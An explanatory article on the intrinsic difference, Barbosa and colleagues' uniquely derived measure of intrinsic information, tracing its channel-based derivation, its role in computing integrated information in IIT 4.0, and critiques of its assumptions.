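# The Intrinsic Difference: Barbosa and Colleagues' Measure of Intrinsic Information

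## Why integrated information theory wanted its own measure of information

The intrinsic difference is a formula for how much information one particular message or state carries for a receiver that cannot recode it or correct its errors. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues introduced the formula in *A measure for intrinsic information* (2020). They proved that it is the only formula, up to a choice of unit, with three properties they thought such a measure should have. One coauthor was Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. According to IIT, consciousness is the irreducible causal power that a physical system has over itself. In 2023 the intrinsic difference became part of the foundation of IIT 4.0, the theory's fourth version. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026), which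 compares measures from several versions, calls it perhaps the most notable change.

IIT assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), for how much consciousness it has, and its proponents apply the theory to machines as well as to people. In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) hold that digital computers have the wrong architecture for consciousness, however well they perform human tasks. That conclusion depends, through several steps, on a way of measuring how far one set of probabilities differs from another, which is how a short mathematical paper on that measure comes up in arguments about AI.

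### From experience to a table of probabilities

IIT starts from experience itself, whereas neuroscientists usually start from the brain or behaviour and look for whatever accompanies experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) take the existence of experience to be beyond doubt and add five properties that they believe every conceivable experience has. These six claims are the theory's axioms. Each has a matching postulate, a requirement on the physical system that underlies the experience.

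| Name | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the physical system... |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | has units that respond to causes and produce effects |
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | has this causal power over itself |
| Information | is this particular one | selects, in its present state, one particular cause state and effect state |
| Integration | is a single whole | selects them as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not |
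| Exclusion | has definite borders | consists of a definite set of units |
| Composition | has parts that stand in relations | has subsets of units with causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

Their example is someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The scene exists for that person. It is a specific scene, and the person sees its left and right sides together. It does not include the wall behind their head. Within the scene, the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room.

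Albantakis and colleagues regard the axioms as irrefutable because trying to conceive of an exception leads to a contradiction. They make a weaker claim for the postulates, which translate the axioms into physical terms, calling them an "inference to a good explanation". This inference also assumes that a world exists independently of experience, that to exist physically is to have causes and effects, and that one should account for things from their smallest units up. A critic can therefore accept every axiom and still reject the postulates.

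All the postulates concern cause–effect power, the capacity to respond to causes and produce effects. To find it, one sets the units of a system to a chosen state and sees what they do next. Observation alone is not enough, as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi illustrate with two units, A and B, that both take their input from a third. The states of A and B correlate, so each carries information about the other in the ordinary sense, but neither has any effect of its own.

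Doing this for every possible state produces a transition probability matrix, a table with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Each cell holds the probability of going from the row's state to the column's. For example, a system might have three units, each of which turns on only if both of the others were on a moment earlier (engineers call such a unit an AND gate). With 1 for on and 0 for off, the three units have eight joint states. If they are set to 110, they go to 001, so the row for 110 has a 1 in the column for 001 and zeros everywhere else. The rows for 000, 100, 010 and 001 all have their 1 in the column for 000. If the units were noisy, the cells would hold fractions. IIT treats this table as the complete description of the system, and Albantakis and colleagues give no additional role to the laws of nature.

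We can then use the table to determine whether a state "makes a difference" by comparing the probabilities given that state with the probabilities expected by chance. This comparison requires a measure of the difference between two distributions.

### Coins, channels and codes

Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, already offers a way to measure information. Its basic quantity is the surprisal of an outcome, log(1/p), where p is the outcome's probability. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Either face of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit. If a biased coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits and tails 3.3 bits. The biased coin's entropy is the average of these two surprisals, weighted by how often each face comes up, which is 0.47 bits.

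The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. The divergence of P from Q is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. For the biased coin against the fair one, heads contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or 0.76, and tails contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or −0.23, for a total of 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not quite a distance, because swapping the coins changes the result to 0.74 bits. It is additive, so the divergence of two independent biased coins from two fair ones is exactly twice that of one biased coin from one fair one.

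Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a noisy line that swaps the faces one time in ten. A receiver who sees "heads" raises the probability that the coin landed heads from 50 to 90 per cent, a shift of 0.53 bits by the sum above. Mutual information is the average of such shifts over everything the receiver might see, and *Causal Composition*, a paper on the causal structure of networks, writes it as an expected KL divergence. Here both reports produce the same shift, so the average is also 0.53 bits.

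Mutual information is an average over states, so it can mislead about particular ones. If one sets the three AND gates to each of their eight states equally often, the mutual information between one moment and the next is 2 bits, but no single state gives 2 bits. Finding the gates in 000 gives 1 bit about their previous state, and finding them in any other state they can reach gives 3 bits.

A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information one can get by choosing how often to send each symbol. For the noisy line it is 0.53 bits per use. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes. A crude code repeats each report three times and has the receiver take the majority, which cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to just under 3 but triples the number of transmissions. Better codes need fewer extra transmissions. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi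 describe a channel with four symbols, each of which can produce either of two outputs. A designer who uses only two of the symbols, chosen so that their outputs never coincide, can send one bit per use without error, which is the channel's capacity. If the designer used all four, a receiver guessing the symbol from each output would be right half the time.

Capacity describes what a sender and a receiver can achieve once they have agreed on a code and the receiver can decode it. A neuron cannot agree on a code with the cells that send it signals. Barbosa and colleagues based their 2020 argument on this difference between what an engineer could recover from a signal and what a component inside the system actually gets from it.

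### Borrowed measures

Until then IIT had taken its measures from elsewhere. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008), which presented the second version of the theory, used the KL divergence, and the three AND gates are its example. Without knowledge of the mechanism, all eight previous states are equally likely. If the gates are now in state 001, the mechanism leaves only one possible previous state, 110. The divergence of this distribution from the uniform one is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. State 000 has four possible predecessors, so it rules out less and gives only 1 bit. Balduzzi and Tononi called this quantity effective information. It is zero both for units that always fire and for units that fire at random, because in both cases the present state leaves every past state as likely as before.

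That version also used the KL divergence to compare the distribution over past states specified by the whole system with the one obtained by treating the parts separately, as *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* explains. Integrated information was whatever the parts could not account for.

For the third version of the theory, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) switched to the earth mover's distance in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. This measure treats probabilities as heaps of earth, one on each state. It is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. The distance between two states is the number of units that differ. A distribution with all its probability on 000 is therefore 1 away from one with all its probability on 001, and 3 away from one with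 all its probability on 111. The KL divergence compares probabilities state by state and ignores which states resemble each other. Oizumi and colleagues thought this was a defect because, from the system's own perspective, it should matter whether two of its elements differ or only one. They treated their choice as provisional, calling the earth mover's distance the "current distance measure of choice".

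Many other measures were available. The physicist Max Tegmark listed seven in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), along with properties one might want in a measure, such as symmetry, a clear interpretation and ease of computation. These are sensible requirements for a statistic, but none of them comes from a claim about what experience is like.

### Why the formula had to be unique

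In *Mechanism Integrated Information* (2021), Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues argued that neither the KL divergence nor the earth mover's distance satisfies the theory's postulates. The KL divergence had been a practical solution, they wrote, but there was "no principled reason to select it over any other measure". The earth mover's distance had been a first attempt to capture how the causes and effects within a system overlap, and the newer theory deals with overlaps separately.

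Measures of difference can disagree about which of two differences is larger, so choosing between them is not like choosing between miles and kilometres. An appendix to the 2021 paper gives an example in which changing the measure changes which units a mechanism's strongest irreducible cause or effect involves. IIT identifies an experience with the structure of such causes and effects, so changing the formula can change the experience that the theory ascribes to the same brain. Barbosa and colleagues argue that an experience has its own character and amount, whichever formula a theorist picks. The theory therefore needs a measure that follows uniquely from its postulates.

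Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano had already held IIT to this standard in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems* (2019). They argued that if consciousness is an observer-independent property and Φ is identical to its level, then no alternative formula for Φ should be consistent with the axioms, and Φ should never be ill-defined. They presented three ways in which the Φ of that time fell short. Their standard applies to the whole calculation of Φ, and the measure of difference is only one part of that calculation, so a proof that this measure is unique meets only part of the standard.

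The demand for a unique measure is also stronger because the theory identifies consciousness with Φ. A clinician who wanted a rough index of whether a patient is conscious could use several formulas, provided they worked. But a proof of uniqueness holds only for a particular list of properties. A different formula, or several, may satisfy a different list, so much depends on where the list came from.

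### Channels first, postulates afterwards

The main text of the 2020 paper does not derive the intrinsic difference from IIT's postulates, although Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe it as the measure that uniquely satisfies three of them. The text does not mention IIT or consciousness, and none of the paper's twenty references is a work on the theory. The argument is based on communication channels. A person sits in a sealed enclosure with a screen for incoming symbols and a keyboard for outgoing ones, and the three properties (causality, specificity and intrinsicality) describe what information could amount to for someone in that position. Simplified neurons appear later as another example of the same situation. A reader can accept the whole argument, including the proof, and still think IIT is entirely wrong, and the proof is not evidence for IIT's axioms.

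In their second paper, published in 2021, Barbosa and colleagues connected the measure to integrated information theory. The two distributions, which had described symbols on a screen, now give the probable effects (or causes) of a mechanism before and after cutting its connections. A mechanism is a set of units in a particular state.

Causality corresponds to the existence postulate. The measure is zero exactly when the cut leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the mechanism then makes no difference. Specificity corresponds to the postulate named information, which requires a mechanism to have a particular effect. The measure therefore takes its value from the single state for which the mechanism makes the most difference, rather than summing over all states. Intrinsicality corresponds to the intrinsicality postulate. If a mechanism fully determines every unit it acts on except one,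 an outside analyst could ignore the exception or give it less weight, but an intrinsic measure cannot. The measure must therefore rise when units that the mechanism fully controls are added, and fall when units over which it has no control are added. Albantakis and colleagues repeat these pairings in IIT 4.0, where they note that the three properties "also have independent justification".

The 2020 measure counts only increases in probability, because a message informs its receiver only by making the right symbol more likely. The 2021 paper counts changes in both directions, because a mechanism can also have an effect by making a state less likely. The name "intrinsic difference" therefore covers two slightly different functions. IIT 4.0 went back to counting only increases, this time for a reason that comes from the theory itself. Albantakis and colleagues read the existence postulate as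 requiring that a system's present state make some effect more likely than chance, and that some cause make the present state more likely than chance.

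## How three communication channels lead to the measure, and where it departs from Shannon

Barbosa and colleagues imagine a person in a sealed room. Symbols arrive from a source outside along wires, each carrying a high or low voltage, and a fixed decoder turns each combination of voltages into one symbol on a screen. Noiseless wires carry whatever the person types to a target outside. The person must relay as much information as possible but cannot agree on a code with the source or the target. The room stands for a neuron, which receives signals through its dendrites and sends them out through its axon.

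There are three rooms to choose from. The single-wire room has one noiseless wire, so its screen shows a dot or a dash. The clean and noisy eight-wire rooms can each show any of 256 characters. All eight wires are noiseless in the clean room, but only one is in the noisy room. The other seven are random, so each delivers the right voltage half the time.

The clean room is the best. If it is taken, the person must choose between the single wire and the noisy room. A channel designer would be indifferent, because with a suitable code either can carry one bit per use. But in the noisy room, only one in 128 characters on the screen matches the one the source sent, and the person cannot tell which. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that the person should take the single wire, and they look for a measure that ranks the rooms this way.

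### Scoring the rooms

The scores depend on two distributions, P and Q. P gives the probability that the source sent each symbol, given the symbol on the screen. Q gives the corresponding probabilities for a channel in which every wire is random, so here all symbols are equally likely. The KL divergence is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all symbols, and the intrinsic difference (ID) is the largest of these terms.

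In the single-wire room, the symbol on the screen is certainly the one the source sent, so p is 1 and q is 1/2. The only nonzero term is 1 × log₂ 2, or 1. In the clean eight-wire room, p is again 1 but q is 1/256, which gives log₂ 256, or 8. In the noisy room, the noiseless wire rules out half of the 256 characters and leaves the other 128 equally likely. The probability of each rises from 1/256 to 1/128, so its term is 1/128 × log₂ 2, or 1/128. The KL divergence sums these 128 terms to get 1 bit, while the ID is just one of them, 1/128.

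| Room | p | q | KL divergence | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wire | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 ibit |
| Clean eight-wire | 1 | 1/256 | 8 bits | 8 ibits |
| Noisy eight-wire | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1 bit | 0.008 ibits |

The bit that the KL divergence measures in the noisy room is real. A designer could tell the source to use only two characters, which differ on the noiseless wire, and tell the receiver to read only that wire. Even through the relay, that wire's voltage reaches the target intact if the person types whatever appears on the screen. But no one knows which wire to read, so the low ID depends on the assumption that the receiver must take the whole character. Although a neuron might learn to ignore a noisy input, Barbosa and colleagues treat changes in connection strength as selecting a different channel, and they leave the effects of learning to future work.

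Barbosa and colleagues describe the ID as the information that actually gets through, which is roughly right. By their count, the single wire relays one correct eight-bit character every 8 uses and the noisy room relays one every 128, so the single wire is 16 times as good. But its ID is 128 times as high. The ratios differ because a correct character in the noisy room counts for only 1 bit (its probability doubled), although the character is eight bits long.

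### The three properties

Let D(P, Q) be the measure we are looking for. Causality requires it to be zero exactly when the source has no connection to the screen:

D(P, Q) = 0 if and only if P = Q.

Specificity requires the value to come from one symbol, because the source sends one symbol at a time. There must be a function f of p and q such that

D(P, Q) = max f(p, q), where the maximum is over all symbols.

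Barbosa and colleagues take the maximum because they assume that source and receiver want as much as possible from each transmission.

Intrinsicality has two parts, which describe what happens when one adds an independent channel to an existing one. The symbols of the combined channel are pairs, and their probabilities are the products of the separate probabilities, written P₁ ⊗ P₂. Let V stand for a noiseless distribution, with all its probability on one symbol, and U for a uniform distribution over m symbols. Then

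expansion: D(V₁ ⊗ V₂, Q₁ ⊗ Q₂) = D(V₁, Q₁) + D(V₂, Q₂)

dilution: D(P ⊗ U, Q ⊗ U) = D(P, Q) / m.

Adding seven noiseless wires to the single wire is expansion, and the value rises from 1 to 8. Adding seven random wires is dilution with m = 128. The KL divergence satisfies causality and expansion. It fails specificity because it is a sum, and dilution because random wires leave it unchanged.

The theorem is that only one function has all three properties:

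D(P, Q) = k max p log(p/q),

where k is any positive constant. Barbosa and colleagues set k to 1. They call log(p/q) the informativeness of a symbol and p its selectivity, and they compare the KL divergence to the total mass of an object and the ID to its density at the densest point. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, compares the ID with mutual information in small networks. One of them has two units, one of which keeps its state while the other always switches off. Its present state fixes the past of the first unit and leaves the past of the second open, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the ID is 0.5.

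The ID can be larger than the KL divergence. The biased coin has a KL divergence of 0.53 bits from a fair coin but an ID of 0.76 ibits, because the ID leaves out the negative term for tails. This is one reason not to interpret ibits as the bits that remain after noise.

### How the proof works

The properties cover only channels without noise and additions that are pure noise. The proof has to show that these extreme cases determine the measure for the channels in between, such as a wire that is right 88 per cent of the time. Barbosa and colleagues give the full proof in an appendix to their 2021 paper, for that paper's version of the measure, which takes the absolute value of f. The appendix also adds to specificity the technical condition that f must be continuous and, apart from certain boundary values, analytic. A power series describes an analytic function around every point, and the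 function's values on a small interval determine it everywhere else.

The argument begins with noiseless channels. Suppose that two of them deliver symbols whose chance probabilities are q and r. The chance probability of the pair is qr, so expansion gives

f(1, qr) = f(1, q) + f(1, r).

A smooth function that turns products into sums in this way must be a logarithm. Causality requires f(1, 1) = 0, so the additive constant is zero and f(1, q) = k log(1/q).

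Dilution then carries this result to smaller values of p. Adding m equally likely random symbols to a noiseless channel changes p from 1 to 1/m and q from r to r/m, and it divides the value by m. Therefore

f(1/m, r/m) = (k/m) log(1/r).

If we write p for 1/m and q for r/m, the right-hand side becomes k p log(p/q). The formula holds when p is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

These points are not enough to determine an analytic function, because they accumulate only at zero, the edge of the range. The function sin(π/p), for example, is zero at all of them but not in between. Barbosa and colleagues therefore use dilution again, this time on pairs of probabilities such as 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing both by 8 gives 1/24 and 1/12, where the formula already holds, so it must also hold for the original pair. The same argument works for a sequence of values that approaches 1/2. Because 1/2 lies inside the range,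 analyticity extends the formula to every p between 0 and 1, and continuity extends it to the end points.

The argument assumes throughout that the expected symbol gives the maximum. The rest of the appendix shows that each alternative leads to a contradiction, because either f would have to jump to infinity somewhere or one of the required equations would fail.

### How many wires are best

With the formula in hand, we can ask how many noisy wires a receiver should have. Suppose that each of N wires is right with probability r, independently of the others. The whole symbol is right with probability r^N, and its chance probability is 1/2^N. The ID is therefore

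r^N × N log₂(2r).

Informativeness grows in proportion to N, while selectivity shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at N = −1/ln r. (The caption to the corresponding figure in the 2020 paper has log(r/2) where it should have log(2r); the misprinted version would make every value negative.)

Barbosa and colleagues give r as 0.88 and report 0.72 ibits for one wire, 2.41 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. If r were exactly 0.88, the values for eight and sixteen wires would be 2.35 and 1.69. The published figures fit r = e^(−1/8), or about 0.8825, which puts the peak at exactly eight wires.

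| Wires | Chance that the whole symbol is right | ID | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.72 ibits | 0.48 bits |
| 8 | 37% | 2.41 ibits | 3.82 bits |
| 16 | 14% | 1.77 ibits | 7.65 bits |

The KL divergence doubles between eight and sixteen wires, because a designer could use every additional wire. Partial noise can also exactly cancel the ID gained from adding wires. If one of eight wires is noiseless and the other seven are right about 78 per cent of the time, the ID is 1 ibit, the same as for the single noiseless wire. The KL divergence is then about 2.7 bits.

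Barbosa and colleagues found the same pattern in a network of simplified neurons. At one noise level, the ID peaked at 2.90 ibits with 8 outputs and fell to 2.10 with 16. The KL divergence kept growing with the number of outputs.

### Other ways to score a single use

Engineers already have a measure for cases when there is no time for long codes. *One-Shot Capacity of Discrete Channels* (Costa, Langberg and Barros, 2010) defines one-shot capacity as the most bits that a single use of a channel can carry without exceeding a given error rate. In the paper's example, a channel has three symbols. The first always arrives intact, the second turns into the first 1 per cent of the time, and the third turns into the first 2 per cent of the time. The capacity is zero if no errors are tolerated, 1 bit at a tolerance of 1 per cent, and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, at 2 per cent.

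One-shot capacity does not capture the situation of the person in the room, because a designer still chooses the symbols and the decoding rule. The noisy eight-wire room has a one-shot capacity of 1 bit with no errors, because the designer can pick two characters that differ on the noiseless wire. The ban on choosing a code, rather than the restriction to a single use, therefore separates the ID from Shannon's approach.

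Barbosa and colleagues see a further advantage in the ID. One-shot capacity depends on a tolerance that someone has to set, which they call subjective, whereas maximising the ID leads to a "specific, principled error rate". For independent wires, an engineer who needed reliable messages would be unlikely to choose this rate. At the peak, r^N is always 1/e, so the symbol as a whole is wrong 63 per cent of the time however good the wires are. If each wire is right 99 per cent of the time, for example, the ID peaks at about a hundred wires, which is enough to bring the symbol's error rate to 63 per cent.

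The Rényi divergences are more similar to the ID. They differ from one another by a number called the order, and van Erven and Harremoës (2012) describe their properties in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. The divergence of order 1 is the KL divergence, and the divergence of infinite order is the largest value of log(p/q), which depends on a single symbol, as specificity requires. But all of these divergences are additive for independent channels, so they lack dilution. Other measures are sub-additive for every pair of independent distributions. Barbosa and colleagues point out that the ID differs from both groups because it is additive when the symbols are certain and sub-additive when they are not.

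Processing the data can therefore increase the ID, whereas Van Erven and Harremoës show that it cannot increase any Rényi divergence, including the KL divergence. If the receiver in the noisy room sorted the 256 characters into two groups according to the noiseless wire, the KL divergence would stay at 1 bit while the ID would rise from 1/128 to 1. Someone who allows recoding will see this as a defect, but Barbosa and colleagues intend it, because the person in the room cannot do the sorting. Calculating the ID therefore requires knowing which symbols a receiver takes as its units.

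### How much the dilution rule decides

Barbosa and colleagues note that the KL divergence is also the only measure that satisfies a certain list of properties, including additivity. The least familiar of the ID's own properties is the exact factor in the dilution rule.

Suppose that m random symbols divided the value by m^a instead of m, where a is some fixed number. The noiseless case stays as it was, so f(1, q) is still k log(1/q). Dilution now gives

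f(1/m, r/m) = (k/m^a) log(1/r),

and the remaining steps lead to k p^a log(p/q). This function satisfies causality, specificity and expansion for any positive a. When a is 0, random wires make no difference and the result is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, although one then has to give up continuity at p = 0. The logarithm thus comes from expansion, and the weight on p comes entirely from the factor one writes into the dilution rule.

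The weight matters for the examples. All versions give the two noiseless rooms 1 and 8, but they disagree about noise:

| Exponent a | Value for the noisy room | Best number of wires (r ≈ 0.88) | Error rate at the best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | – |
| 1/2 | 0.09 | 16 | 86% |
| 1 (the ID) | 0.008 | 8 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.00006 | 4 | 39% |

Every positive exponent ranks the single wire above the noisy room, so the thought experiment supports some form of dilution, but not a = 1 in particular. The error rate that the ID selects also depends on the exponent, so although users of the ID don't have to choose an error tolerance, the dilution rule in effect sets one for them.

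Barbosa and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2021, when they wrote that one might find the factor "somewhat arbitrary". They replied that it follows from specificity. If information is about one particular state, they argued, then adding m equally likely alternatives divides the causal power over that state by m, so the factor has to be 1/m. Adding the alternatives certainly divides the state's probability by m, but they assume that causal power shrinks in the same proportion. Specificity does not guarantee this, because it requires only that the value come from a single state. The function p^a log(p/q) meets that requirement for any exponent a.

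There is a reasonable argument for the assumption. In the 2020 paper, Barbosa and colleagues observe that the extended channel transmits the original signal correctly 1/m as often. If we score a channel by what it delivers over many uses, a symbol that is right half as often is worth half as much, so a is 1. This is a natural way to score a relay, but it adds a premise about how to value an unreliable symbol, and an average over repeated uses fits poorly with a measure of what one symbol conveys in one transmission.

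*Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) summarises the property without the exact factor, requiring only that the value be smaller when one adds units that the mechanism does not affect. Every positive exponent on p satisfies that version, so it would not yield a unique formula. Some results do not depend on the weight p, however. The same paper reports that its limits on integrated information also hold for pointwise mutual information, which is log(p/q) without that weight.

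## From one noisy unit to Φ in IIT 4.0

Suppose a single unit keeps its present state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. If it is on now, its next state has the same probabilities as a toss of the biased coin, so its intrinsic difference from chance is also 0.76 ibits. If it never switched, the value would be 1 ibit.

IIT 4.0 repeats this kind of calculation many times to get two quantities. System integrated information (φs) is the information a system loses when it is cut at its weakest point, and it determines which sets of units count as substrates of consciousness. Φ, the amount of consciousness, is a sum over the causes, effects and overlaps inside such a substrate.

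### Finding the effect and the cause

Take two units, each of which copies the other with probability 0.9, and suppose that both are on. For each possible next state, Albantakis and colleagues define the intrinsic effect information as

p(next | now) × log₂[p(next | now) / p(next)].

Here p(next) is the chance probability, which one gets by setting the system to each of its states equally often and averaging the results.

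| Next state | Probability | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Only the first on | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Only the second on | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Both off | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The state with the highest score is the system's effect state. Here it is "both on", and the system's intrinsic effect information is 1.37 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues justify taking the maximum with a "principle of maximal existence", according to which what exists is whatever exists the most.

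The formula for causes is slightly different:

p(past | now) × log₂[p(now | past) / p(now)].

The logarithm measures how much a past state raises the probability of the present one. The factor in front is the probability of that past state given the present one, which Bayes' rule gives if all past states are equally likely beforehand. For the copying pair, the cause state is also "both on", and the value is again 1.37.

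In this version of the theory, noise lowers the intrinsic information of both the cause and the effect. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, describe four deterministic units whose present state has one possible cause and one possible effect, each with an intrinsic information of 4 ibits. If one unit goes to its expected state only 60 per cent of the time, both values fall to 1.95. If that unit is deterministic but duplicates the function of another, two past states can lead to the present one, and the values are 1.5 for the cause and 3 for the effect. Marshall and colleagues concluded that a system needs high determinism to have high φs.

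### Cutting the system

The next step tests whether the system has its cause and effect as a whole. It divides the units into parts and cuts each part's inputs, outputs or both. Random noise replaces whatever the cut connections carried. The score of a cut has the same form as before, but the probability after the cut replaces the chance probability. The cause and effect states stay the same.

If we cut one connection in the copying pair, the unit that has lost its input turns on half the time. The probability of "both on" falls from 0.81 to 0.45, which gives the cut a score of 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.45), or 0.69 ibits. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 0.25 and gives a score of 1.37 ibits.

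Each cut has a cause score and an effect score, and the lower one counts because IIT requires a system to have both. The minimum partition is the cut that makes the least difference. To find it, one divides each cut's score by the highest score that any system could have for that cut, because comparing raw scores would favour cuts that sever few connections. Marshall and colleagues proved that this maximum equals the number of possible connections that the cut severs. φs is the undivided score of the minimum partition.

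In the copying pair, 0.69 divided by 1 equals 1.37 divided by 2, so the cuts tie. IIT 4.0 takes the tied partition with the larger score before division, so φs, the system's integrated information, is 1.37 rather than 0.69. Oddly, this means a tiny change in one connection can halve φs. If one unit were right 89 per cent of the time instead of 90, the tie would disappear, the minimum partition would cut only the weaker connection, and φs would be 0.67.

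### From φs to Φ

Many overlapping sets of units can have positive φs. A set is a complex, and so a substrate of consciousness, if its φs is higher than that of every set that overlaps with it. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, three units together have a φs of 0.13, two of them have 0.17, and one of those two alone has 0.04. The set of two is therefore the complex. The search for complexes then continues among the remaining units.

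One calculates Φ only after finding a complex. Every subset of the complex's units is a candidate mechanism, with its own cause and effect among those units. A mechanism together with its cause and effect is a distinction if no cut leaves the cause or effect intact and both agree with the states already chosen for the whole system. A relation is an overlap between causes or effects that involve the same units in the same states. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations.

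In the copying pair, the first unit makes the second turn on with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, which gives its effect a value of 0.76 ibits. Its cause has the same value, so the unit contributes a distinction of 0.76. Its cause and effect both consist of the second unit being on, so they overlap, and this relation adds another 0.76. The second unit contributes the same amounts. The two units taken together contribute nothing, because separating them into two independent lines changes no probability. Φ is therefore 3.05 ibits, while φs is 1.37.

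In larger systems, the two quantities can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues compared two networks of six units, each with one unit on and five off. The first is a ring in which each unit copies the one before it about 98 per cent of the time. It has a φs of 1.74 and a Φ of 7.65. Its six units contribute distinctions of 0.96 each, and four overlaps, or relations, contribute 0.48 each. Two other overlaps do not count because the effect and the cause involved specify different states for the shared unit. The second network is a lattice of units with varied connections. It has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and its Φ is 11,452. Most of the difference comes from counting overlaps, which is separate from the choice of the intrinsic difference.

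### Which parts the theorem covers

The uniqueness theorem is about comparing two probability distributions. The effect information of a whole system is such a comparison, but several later steps toward Φ are not.

One departure from the 2021 version of the measure is in how negative values are treated. The 2021 version took absolute values, so it could select a state that had become less likely. Suppose four states have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when the mechanism is intact, and 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 after a cut. The first state has an absolute score of 0.26, and each of the others scores 0.17. The 2021 version therefore selects the first state, although the intact mechanism makes it less likely. A measure that counts only increases selects one of the others. In one of Barbosa and colleagues' examples, a mechanism's effect is that three noisy AND gates are all off, even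 though the mechanism lowers the probability of that state. They conceded that this might seem counterintuitive, but argued that the state was still by far the most likely one and that its probability had changed.

IIT 4.0 removed the absolute value. When it compares a system with its chance probabilities, at least one state has a positive score unless the distributions are identical. But when it compares the intact system with the cut one, the state is already fixed, and a cut can make that state more likely, which gives a negative score. Albantakis and colleagues set negative scores to zero. Because the result uses one chosen state instead of the maximum over states, it is not an intrinsic difference between the intact and cut distributions. It can be zero even when the distributions differ, which the causality property rules out for the ID.

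Uniqueness holds with or without the absolute value, so the choice between the two versions rests on how one reads the existence postulate.

The cause side is another exception, and Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not strictly equivalent" to the ID. Before any cut, the formula gives the same number as an ID from the uniform distribution if all past states start out equally likely. After a cut, the numbers can differ. Suppose that unit A turns on only if both A and B were on, that B copies A, and that both are on now. The only possible past state is "both on", and this remains true if we cut the connection from A to B, so an ID between the distributions over past states would be zero. The IIT 4.0 formula gives 1 ibit, because the cut halves the probability that this past state would produce the present one. The theorem does not single out this measure, though it is a sensible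 one.

### Ties and the uniqueness of Φ

Even a unique measure of difference does not guarantee a unique Φ, because several causes or effects can share the highest score. In *Computing Integrated Information*, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) pointed out this problem in IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, and responded by making Φ depend only on the maximum amount of integration, whichever distribution reached it. In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019), Kyumin Moon describes a mechanism of two units, A and B, with two equally strong causes, one involving the past state of A and B and the other that of C and D. The theory requires one definite cause, so Moon proposed a further criterion for such ties.

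Jake Hanson and Sara Walker used these ties to make a broader objection, also to IIT 3.0. They argued that the same system in the same state can have several values of Φ, depending on which of the tied options a program keeps. If so, the theory does not determine how conscious the system is.

Barbosa and colleagues had replied to the general worry about ties in 2021. They argued that ties should be "exceedingly rare" in physical systems, whose connections vary in strength and contain some noise. They also expected any ties to be briefer than an experience. Their reply is plausible for brains, but less helpful for the small symmetrical networks on which researchers actually calculate Φ.

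IIT 4.0 instead has explicit rules for ties. If several cause or effect states of a system tie, Albantakis and colleagues choose the one with the highest φs and then, if they still tie, the one that leads to the highest Φ. They expect any remaining options to give structures that are identical from the system's own perspective. If overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, none of them is a complex, and the next best system that is not tied takes their place. These rules answer much of the objection, since a program that follows them no longer keeps an arbitrary option. But the rules are additions to the theorem, and Albantakis and colleagues list the treatment of ties among the choices that "remain open to further evaluation".

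### Why a perfect copier now scores zero

In April 2026, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, three of the theory's developers, changed the definition of intrinsic information in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. They begin with a unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter can set it to on or off and discover that it copies itself. But if the unit is on and nobody interferes, it was always on and always will be. They argue that such a unit cannot make a difference to itself, because it has no alternatives.

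They therefore renamed the old quantity intrinsic specification and added a second, intrinsic differentiation. Differentiation is the surprisal, −log₂ p, of the chosen cause or effect state, so it is zero when that state is certain. Intrinsic information is now the smaller of specification and differentiation, again taking the lower of the cause and effect values. φs cannot exceed intrinsic information.

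For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, the new formula is

φs = min{p log₂(2p), −log₂ p}.

The first term rises with p and the second falls. They meet at p = 0.744, where φs reaches its maximum of 0.427 ibits. Applying both definitions to the earlier examples gives:

| System | φs before | φs after |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, p = 0.744 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| One unit, p = 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
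| One unit, p = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying pair, p = 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| Ring of six, p ≈ 0.98 | 1.74 | 0.16 |

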